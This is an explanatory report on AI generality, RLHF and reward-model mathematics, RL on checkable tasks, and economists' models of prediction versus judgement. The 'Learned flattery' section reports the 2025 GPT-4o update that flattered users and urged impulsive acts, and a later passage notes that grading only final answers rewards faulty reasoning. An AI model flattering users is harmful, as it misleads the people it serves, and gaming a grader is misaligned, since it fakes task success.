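Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, contains the hardest ones, which are at research level. The best model scored about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, on a version that has since had errors corrected. This large gain in one ability wouldn't raise the total on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery of tests, because GPT-5 already had full marks for the mathematics that a well-educated adult might know. Full marks for reasoning about new problems, the category in which they place the ARC puzzles, would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%.

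METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. It calls the length at which a model succeeds half the time the model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability but only about 15 minutes at 80%. By May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and considered its own test tasks too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

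The difference between a 50% and an 80% success rate matters for generality as well as for practical use. A system that finishes a task half the time has the ability in some sense, but not the steady competence people usually mean when they say a colleague can do something. Time horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks with clear success criteria, so they leave out a lot of ordinary work.

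### Has general intelligence been reached?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in a 2026 *Nature* comment that machines already have general intelligence. They reason that it can't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either. Agüera y Arcas agrees. He told the Poggio Lab that he finds it confusing to deny general intelligence to models that are better than he is at so many things.

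Others point to what current systems still lack. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd argued that leading models were still weaker than human experts at novel research and at leading a company, and couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game. The last example no longer holds, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, denied in September that Astra was AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doesn't think that large language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

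ARC Prize designed the test that Astra passed. Its president, Greg Kamradt, described the result in OpenAI's announcement as effectively human parity "on the benchmark". But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real situations lack.

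Much of this disagreement is about the definition. This report defines general cognition as the ability to do a wide range of mental tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and by that definition the best current systems have it to a considerable degree. Astra's results with new games are hard to explain if such systems can only repeat what they saw in training, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it practised on similar games. Stricter definitions require a system to be able to learn every skill a person can, or to match an educated adult in all ten abilities, and nobody has shown that any system does either.

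### Whether uneven ability counts against generality

Researchers call a system's abilities "jagged" when it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. Progress can be jagged too. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same harness, but TNW reported that the two models initially tied on Artificial Analysis's general index. Astra had improved at long office tasks but had got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

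Agüera y Arcas replies that people's abilities are jagged too. He compares humans and language models to two keys whose teeth don't match. A model's weaknesses stand out because people design most tests around what people find easy. If machines wrote the tests, humans might fail because they can't read a long novel in a minute.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single odd failure as decisive, but a weaker one when a whole ability is missing. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory allows for people to have strengths and weaknesses, but a severe deficit in one broad ability usually makes ordinary life difficult. Agüera y Arcas accepts that models lack proper long-term memory. They can process a text as long as *The Lord of the Rings* at once, but he says they start to perform badly when too much accumulates, because they can't forget and they lose track of changes in their instructions.

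The case of Henry Molaison suggests that even this gap doesn't rule out general intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average. He could reason and hold a conversation, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. Someone can therefore have general intelligence and still be unable to do a particular job.

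Whether a system can replace human judgement depends more on its particular strengths and weaknesses than on whether it qualifies as general cognition. A model without lasting memory might assess a single loan application very well but be a poor choice to supervise a child's care over several years, where much depends on remembering what happened before. People can compensate for a colleague's weakness when they know about it, but a machine's abilities can be so uneven that its weaknesses are hard to predict from its strengths.

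The breadth of current systems should also not be credited to prediction alone. OpenAI describes Astra as the result of pretraining, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), and work to make it follow people's intentions. Its success is good evidence that this mix of training can produce broad ability, but weaker evidence that predicting text would have been enough.

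## What human teaching and feedback add

In post-training, people show a model what they want and reward it for doing well, much as Alan Turing (1950) proposed before anyone had built a learning machine of any size. He wanted a computer that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He estimated that sixty people might be able to write the program by hand in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded, so he looked for a quicker way.

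### Turing's child machine

Turing noted that an adult's mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the "judgment of the experimenter" taking the place of natural selection.

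Part of the education would consist of rewards and punishments. Turing defined these without assuming that the machine feels anything: a reward makes the behaviour that led to it more likely, and a punishment makes it less likely. Engineers now call this reinforcement learning. Turing saw that its main weakness is how little it can convey. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore also wanted other channels, such as orders in a language the machine could follow.

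Pretrained language models already have a language, and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether they could use written criticism of their outputs. In a simple trial, people asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a version with 6.7 billion and about 1% for two smaller ones. Turing's extra channel is useful only once a model has learned enough from text to understand what the teacher writes.

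### Examples, comparisons and the reward model

A model that only predicts web text may respond to a question with more questions, because on many web pages one question follows another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model meant to do what the user asks. The company hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in stages.

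The contractors began by writing good answers to users' requests. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers for about 13,000 requests, using the same measure of error as in pretraining. The model learns to imitate the contractors, as driving software learns to imitate recorded drivers. But good answers take a long time to write, and an example doesn't show the model how much worse another answer would have been.

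Next, the model wrote between four and nine answers to the same request, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons between pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The scores are linked to people's choices by a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

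P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the spam filter's formula, but it uses the gap between two answers' scores instead of the total. If the scores are equal, the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other is 50%. The chance that they prefer the higher-scoring answer is 73% if the gap is 1 and 88% if the gap is 2.

The error is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, which here is the contractor's choice. The error is 0.31 if the reward model scored the chosen answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored the chosen answer 1 point below. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward the reverse order.

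Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 5 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 3 doesn't show that an answer is good, only that people would usually choose it over one that scored 2. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the contractors' own answers scored zero on average. The reward model therefore predicts people's choices, but whether it also exercises judgement about payoffs is a separate question.

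People's choices also vary. Pairs of contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for contractors whose rankings they had been trained on, and 69.6% of the time for contractors whose rankings they had not. The models had therefore learned something that this small group of people shared, and not just the habits of individuals.

### Reweighting the original predictor

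In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a restraint, the language model might drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For an answer y, training tries to raise the average of

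r(y) − β ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

where p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to the answer, p(y) is the probability that the new model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For InstructGPT, the starting model was the one that had already learned to imitate the contractors. The mathematics is the same if developers start directly from a pretrained model.

The best possible result has a simple form:

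p*(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by e^(r/β), and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into the quantity that training tries to raise. Its average becomes

β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p*(y))

Z does not depend on the new model. The sum is never negative and equals zero only when p and p* are the same, so no other set of probabilities does as well as p*.

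Suppose that the starting model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and that the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β = 1, the first answer's weight is 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and the second's is 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each by their total, 1.64, gives 0.55 and 0.45. The result depends heavily on β:

| | Answer with reward 0 | Answer with reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.10 |
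| β = 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

People would choose the second answer 88% of the time, but with β = 1 the trained model still writes the first one slightly more often, because the starting model was so much more likely to write it. An answer that the starting model would write once in a million attempts needs a score about 14β above every other answer to become as likely as all the others combined. If the starting model had zero probability of writing an answer, no reward could make the trained model write it.

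Actual training only approximates this ideal. It adjusts parameters that affect every answer, so feedback on one request changes the model's behaviour on others. InstructGPT could follow some instructions in other languages, even though more than 96% of its training data was in English.

### Whether the assistant still predicts

After this training, the model's probabilities no longer estimate what comes next in any existing body of text. In the example, the starting model gave the second answer a probability of 10%, as an estimate of how often people would write it. The 45% it has after training reflects both what people write and what they like. A trained assistant therefore predicts ordinary text less well than the model it came from, at least where the rewards have changed its probabilities.

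The label "prediction" still has a good defence, because the reweighting formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The starting probability corresponds to the prior belief, and e^(r/β) corresponds to the evidence. On this reading, the assistant predicts what a text that people rated highly would say. The reward model is also a predictor, so the whole system consists of predictions.

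Both descriptions fit the same mathematics. But the second faces the triviality objection again, because it fits any system that prefers some outputs to others. It also leaves out that somebody had to decide which texts deserved a high rating, which matters for the argument about judgement. People also had to choose the value of β and the contractors, and no amount of ordinary text would have settled those choices.

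### What the teaching instils

Training on the contractors' preferences greatly changed the model's behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The InstructGPT models still accepted false premises in questions, and without a corrective step their scores fell on some standard tests of reading and translation.

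Turing's point about information makes it unlikely that the rankings taught the model much about the world. Ranking nine answers conveys at most 18.5 bits, because there are 362,880 possible orders. The contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 requests, so their rankings carried at most 610,000 bits in total. By Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, a novel contains about as much. That much information can change behaviour, but it can't contain the facts and skills that InstructGPT displayed.

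*LIMA* (2023) generalized this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later teaching mainly shows it which style of answer to use. To test this, the researchers trained a pretrained model on only 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers. People in a controlled study rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to *OpenScholar* (2024).

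That is a striking result for 1,000 examples, although people preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. Ratings of answers to everyday requests are also a weak test of ability, since people may prefer an answer for its style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that light methods work to a certain degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that supporters have relied on three different findings: that few examples are enough, that developers need to change few parameters, and that a good prompt can sometimes replace training. It also argues that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Without such definitions, it is unclear whether a model that stops inventing facts is showing a new ability or a new style.

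The hypothesis is probably close to the truth for human feedback of the kind used in InstructGPT. The contractors taught the model what people want from an assistant, and the model already had most of what it needed to provide that. But deciding what people want is a large part of what economists mean by judgement, so human feedback can add little information and still be the part that matters for whether machine learning can replace human judgement.

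### Learned flattery

A model trained on human approval may learn to say what pleases people. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

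The update had added a reward signal based on users' clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The thumbs data may therefore not have been the only cause. In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

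Under the reweighting formula, a mild preference can produce extreme behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose a flattering answer over an equally useful plain one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.5. If the starting model flatters in 10% of its answers and β is 0.1, the ideal trained model flatters in 94% of them. Training can therefore produce near-constant flattery even if no user wants it, because a slight preference for flattery in each comparison is enough.

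OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the training. The company gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the good results with users. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers had noticed a problem that better prediction of the ratings would not have fixed, because people can give good ratings to answers that are bad for them.

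### Learning from checkable outcomes

Machines can learn some tasks without human feedback. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned the board game Go by playing against itself, using only the rules and the result of each game. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. No human player could have taught it to play that well, because none played at that level.

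Developers have since applied the idea to language models, using tasks whose results a program can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the ability to check results automatically as one reason reinforcement learning became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek started with a base model, one that has only been pretrained, and used rewards to reinforce whatever patterns of reasoning led to right answers. Habits such as going back to correct a mistake became more common, although nobody had programmed them.

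In a common version of this training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. Each attempt's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

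If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. AlphaGo Zero avoided this difficulty because one side always won when it played itself. A language model needs some chance of success before rewards can help it, so it depends on what it learned in pretraining. This raises the question of whether training with rewards gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably.

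### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. An invented case with two problems shows how the ranking of two models can change as k grows:

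| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 5% | 0% |
| Average with 1 attempt (pass@1) | 5% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts (pass@256) | Almost 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the average score on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

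A base model could reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 out of 25, at least one attempt was sound throughout. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them itself. The researchers concluded that current training of this kind makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but does not produce new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

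The phrase "already in the base model" can mislead, though, because a program that types tokens at random could also write any proof, given enough attempts, and nobody would credit it with mathematical ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical on today's computers. That answers the objection only for tasks where answers can be reliably checked. When someone asks for advice and can't tell which of 256 answers is right, raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 90% improves the model's ability by any ordinary standard.

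### Replies from 2025 and 2026

One reply is that the tests were too similar to what the models had already been trained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch, so that all the training data was known. (This is not the Yue who led the earlier study.) In pretraining, the models learned to solve word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning then made them more reliable on such problems but did not raise the share they could solve in 128 attempts, which is consistent with the earlier study.

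The result was different on longer problems. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised the share they could solve within 128 attempts, even for problems with 15 to 20 operations. An answer counted only if every step was right. The training problems had to be at the edge of the models' competence, since much harder ones taught them little. The models also needed some exposure to a type of story in pretraining for their skill to carry over to it: 1% of the pretraining data was enough, but 0.1% or less was not.

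Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied what changes during such training. They used puzzles in which a number goes through a series of operations. In some, the task is to find the result, and the natural method is to work forwards. In others, the result is given and the task is to find the starting number, which is easier by working backwards. They trained one model on only forward solutions, another on only backward solutions, and a third on a random mixture. At first all three solved about 80% of short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forward model levelled off at about 60% and the backward model at about 50%, but the mixed model reached at least 95%. The mixed model had learned which method suited which puzzle, while neither of the others had developed the method it lacked.

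Results on combining skills are mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate mathematical skills often couldn't combine them, and that their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made models substantially better at combining known operations on strings of letters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) offers a likely explanation for the difference, which is that models have to practise on tasks that combine skills, not just on each skill separately. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts such combinations as new capabilities.

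Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed groups in which every attempt fails. They identified the problems a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, gave it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that a base model's limits can be extended, but the new material came from a teacher, which is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

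*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that reinforcement learning may improve a model's reasoning by changing only a small share of its token choices. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's success rate on 120 problems from a US mathematics competition from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. Replacing about 4% of tokens in this way recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

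Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. The later choices were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, the success rate fell to 4.5%. The gain came from stopping to check at the right points, not from the word itself. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61%, while the mixture of the two solved 67.5%. The researchers caution that this does not prove that reinforcement learning creates lines of reasoning that the base model lacked.

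Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. No study here shows a model inventing a basic method it had no trace of before, and several show models failing to do so. But nearly all difficult thinking consists of combining familiar steps and choosing well among them, and training on checkable outcomes improves both under the right conditions. So the superficial alignment hypothesis is too strong if it means that later training teaches only style. These experiments used small models and short training runs, and outsiders can't easily repeat them on the largest systems because leading companies rarely release their base models.

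### Where people still enter

When a program scores a model's answers, people no longer rate each one, but they still decide what the program rewards. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but it still relied on the rules of Go, which people invented and which make the winner clear. *SARL* (2026) describes the lack of such clear answers in other areas as a bottleneck for this kind of training.

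People choose the tasks, and their choice has a large effect. In the experiments with word problems, whether the same method extended what a model could do depended on how hard the practice problems were. A program can help select tasks by measuring how often a model succeeds, as Cai and colleagues did, but it can't determine whether people need better competition mathematics or better advice for tenants.

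People also write the marking criteria. A program that checks only the final answer will reward a solution that reaches the right number by faulty steps. When researchers trained models on word problems, marking the steps as well made this less common. A letter to a landlord has no final answer to check, but someone could list the requirements for a good letter, such as giving the right deadline and making no false threats, and have another model mark letters against the list. The marking is then automatic, but whoever wrote the list decided that a false threat is worse than a weak letter.

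Finally, people decide what counts as success when aims conflict. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They said the result reflected the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not "human values" in general. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI lists several things its reward signals are meant to capture, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. It says the weight given to each shapes how the model behaves, and that choosing the signals is difficult.

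Much of the judgement in a trained model did come from people, as the economists' argument would suggest, but that doesn't mean the model has none. A junior doctor also learns from senior colleagues what to worry about, and we don't say the judgement is still theirs when she applies it to a patient they have never seen. Unlike the doctor, a model can apply what it learned to any number of requests without asking its teachers again. About 40 contractors supplied the preferences for InstructGPT, so a model may need human judgement from only a few people.

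## Judgement as deciding what matters

The economists' argument depends most on the claim that machine learning does not supply judgement. They use "judgement" to mean judging payoffs, or how good or bad each action would be. Economic models usually leave this out because they assume that people already know the payoffs. Prat calls that assumption highly unrealistic, and credit-card fraud shows why.

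### A bank and a suspicious payment

A bank must approve or refuse each card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent, the decision would be easy. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, a bank that isn't sure also needs to know how much it loses by refusing a legitimate payment and how much by approving a fraudulent one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $200 and refusing a legitimate one costs it $10. If p is the probability of fraud, refusing is better when 200p is greater than 10(1 − p), or when p is above 4.8%. But some customers cancel their cards after a refusal. If that raises the average cost of refusing a legitimate payment to $100, the cutoff rises to 33%. The bank should then approve a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, which it should refuse if the cost is only $10. The bank can't learn which cost is right from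 more accurate fraud detection.

In the economists' notation, θ is the state of the world (here, fraudulent or legitimate), x is the action, and u(x, θ) is the payoff from taking that action in that state. Prediction gives information about θ, while judgement reveals u(x, θ).

### The value of each alone and of both together

Their model has one safe action, which pays the same in every state, and one risky action. Suppose a family can visit relatives, which it values at 6 in any weather, or go on its first walking holiday. The weather will be hot with probability 0.55 and cool with probability 0.45. Walking in the heat would be worth either 10 or 0 to the family, with equal chances, and so would walking in cool weather. The family can find out which only by thinking about what it enjoys. If thinking costs nothing, the expected payoffs are:

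| What the family knows | When it goes walking | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the weather nor its payoffs | Never | 6 |
| The weather (prediction alone) | Never | 6 |
| Its payoffs (judgement alone) | When it would enjoy walking in both kinds of weather | 7 |
| Both | When it would enjoy walking in the weather that is coming | 8 |

A forecast alone doesn't help, because the walking holiday is worth 5 on average whatever the weather, and seeing the relatives is worth 6. With judgement alone, the family might learn that it would enjoy walking only in the heat, the more likely weather. The holiday would then be worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 on average, still less than 6. The family therefore goes walking only if it would enjoy walking in both kinds of weather, which has a probability of 0.25, so its expected payoff is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. With both a forecast and judgement, the family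 knows whether it would enjoy walking in the coming weather. The probability that it would is 0.5, so the expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

Judgement adds 1 without a forecast and 2 with one, so judgement and forecasts are complements. The forecast has no value without judgement only because the family starts with no more reason to expect a good walk in one kind of weather than in the other.

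### When judgement takes time

In the full model, thinking delays the decision and may not succeed at first. Let λ be the chance that the family works out its payoff for one kind of weather in one period, and let each period of delay multiply the value of a payoff by δ, which is less than 1. The family succeeds immediately with probability λ, one period later with probability (1 − λ)λ, and so on. Adding up these chances, each discounted for the delay, gives

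q = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

This number measures the quality of judgement. It equals 1 if the family always succeeds at once, and it multiplies the family's gain from thinking before it decides. If δ is 0.9, for example, a quality of 0.75 means a 23% chance of success in each period.

With a forecast, the family has to think only about the weather that is coming. Its expected payoff is 8q, so thinking is worthwhile if q is above 0.75. Without a forecast, it starts with hot weather, which is more likely. If it would dislike walking in the heat, it visits the relatives. If it would enjoy that, it has two options:

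- It can go walking without further thought. The holiday is then worth 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.75, and the whole plan is worth q(0.5 × 7.75 + 0.5 × 6) = 6.875q. This is better than not thinking at all if q is above 0.87.
- It can think about cool weather as well before deciding. That plan is worth q(0.5 × 8q + 0.5 × 6) = q(4q + 3), which is the better of the two plans if q is above 0.97.

| Quality of judgement (q) | Payoff without a forecast | Payoff with a forecast | Gain from the forecast |
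|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 6.19 | 7.20 | 1.01 |
| 0.97 | 6.67 | 7.76 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

The last column illustrates Agrawal and colleagues' Proposition 2. As judgement improves, the gain from a forecast rises until q reaches about 0.97, then falls slightly. Prediction and judgement are therefore complements up to that point and substitutes above it. A family that thinks very efficiently will consider both kinds of weather if it has no forecast, so better thinking helps it twice, compared with only once when it has a forecast.

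The economists say that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult. That condition describes the lower limit. Below 0.75 the family doesn't think at all, and a forecast is useless to it. Proposition 2 adds an upper limit.

The substitution is mild in this example, since even a perfect judge gains 1 from a forecast. The machine also does none of the judging. With a forecast, the family doesn't have to think about weather that won't come, but they still have to work out whether they would enjoy the walk.

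### Which judgements gain value

A companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), shows that better prediction can raise the value of one kind of judgement and lower the value of another. In this paper, people start with a rough idea of the payoffs and use judgement to notice something they had overlooked.

Suppose the family expects a walking holiday to be worth 10 in good weather and 0 in bad, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is 5, which is less than the value of visiting the relatives, so without a forecast the family plans to visit them. If someone realises that friends could come too, which would make the holiday worth 15 in good weather, the average rises to 7.5 and the family goes walking. If someone instead remembers a child's bad knee, which would reduce the value in good weather to 5, the plan stays the same.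 With a forecast of good weather, the family already intends to go walking, so realising that friends could come changes nothing, but remembering the knee leads the family to visit the relatives instead.

Good predictions encourage people to take risks, so judgement that finds hidden costs becomes more valuable, while judgement that spots hidden opportunities becomes less valuable. The economists conclude that not all human judgement will complement AI.

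They also explain why people might leave decisions to a machine even where they could improve on its choices. In their model, a person who oversees more kinds of decisions judges each one less well, so it is best to concentrate on the decisions where judgement matters most and follow the machine's prediction in the others. The person keeps formal authority over all of them, but in practice the machine decides some.

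### What the model takes for granted

Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote that they "assume that only humans can do judgment", so none of these results shows that machines can't judge payoffs. Proposition 2 describes only what happens to the value of judgement if people have to supply it.

Agrawal and colleagues base the assumption on the state of AI research when they first circulated the paper, in January 2018. They thought an AI had no way to infer what people value, apart from some rudimentary experiments in closed environments. Later research can overturn that claim.

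Agrawal and colleagues also concede that programmers can build judgement into a machine. A self-driving car doesn't have to work out how bad a collision is, because someone has already decided what it should do in each situation. They speculate that machines will handle the most common situations, where people know the best action, and the rarest, where nobody knows enough to improve on a default rule. People would judge the situations in between, but Agrawal and colleagues add that others could study those judgements and program them too.

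*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* gives a different reason for treating judgement as human. Agrawal and colleagues say that people use judgement when they can't describe their goal well enough to write it in code, and they connect it with intuition and analogy. This definition has two problems. First, if judgement is whatever nobody can describe to a machine, then anything a machine learns to do stops being judgement, and machines lack it by definition. Second, a machine can learn things that nobody can describe. In the economists' own example, people can't explain how they know a familiar face, but software learns to name faces from labelled photographs. Human choices could serve as labels in the same way.

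### Learning payoffs from choices and ratings

Economists were inferring payoffs from choices long before modern machine learning. In the early 1970s, before a new rail system opened around San Francisco, Daniel McFadden studied how local people travelled to work. From their choices he estimated how much they minded the cost of a journey and the time spent walking, waiting and riding. He used these estimates to put a value on the new trains, which none of those commuters had yet been able to choose, and forecast that 6.3% of commuters would take them. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual share was 6.2%. McFadden later said that such accuracy was partly luck.

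Ratings work too. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the preferences of new contractors almost as well as another contractor's opinion would have.

Language models can also predict what a particular person thinks. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and his colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and had the model answer a long social survey as that person would. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers. The model predicted their answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own two weeks later. Most of the survey asked about general attitudes, however, and a person with a stable opinion about taxes may still not know whether to accept a job offer.

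These results show that the assumption doesn't hold as a general rule. People's choices, ratings and conversation reflect their payoffs, and machines can learn from them. But this evidence can be misleading. Suppose a bank's staff refuse every payment with a fraud risk above 5%. If they know the true risks and are weighing the costs, they must be treating a fraud as 19 times as costly as a wrongful refusal, since 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. But if they believe that a 5% risk is really 10%, the same behaviour implies a ratio of only 9. Their behaviour alone can't show which ratio is right, because it depends on both what they believe and what they value.

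Neither ratio measures what the bank actually loses. The staff may not know how many refused customers leave. A model trained on their decisions would learn the costs they assume and repeat any mistakes in those assumptions.

### University admissions

Prat's example of university admissions involves that last difficulty, because nobody knows what high grades are worth to the university in the long run. Prat recommends finding out through theory-guided studies of the past or through qualitative research.

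Prat mentions two further problems with the data. The university has grades only for admitted applicants who enrolled. Applicants also respond to the admissions system, with the help of an industry of consultants, so a new selection rule changes the behaviour it was meant to predict. Bank fraud detection has the same problem, since criminals adapt to the software. There are no data on how people will respond to an untried rule, so Prat recommends modelling their response.

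These are good reasons to doubt that a model trained on student records could run admissions. But they are examples of the identification problem, which also affects a dean who relies on experience, because her experience has the same gaps. The alternatives Prat recommends are ways of reasoning, and he doesn't show that only a person could use them. A language model can read interviews with former students and propose theories about them, although we would still need evidence that the theories were any good.

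The example also mixes a question of fact with a question of priorities. How admitting high-grade applicants affects the university's reputation and income is a question of fact, however hard it is to answer. The question of priorities is how much reputation matters compared with income, or with producing ethical graduates, which Prat also lists among the aims. Two universities could agree on every fact about their graduates and still choose different students because their priorities differ. More information about graduates wouldn't settle that difference.

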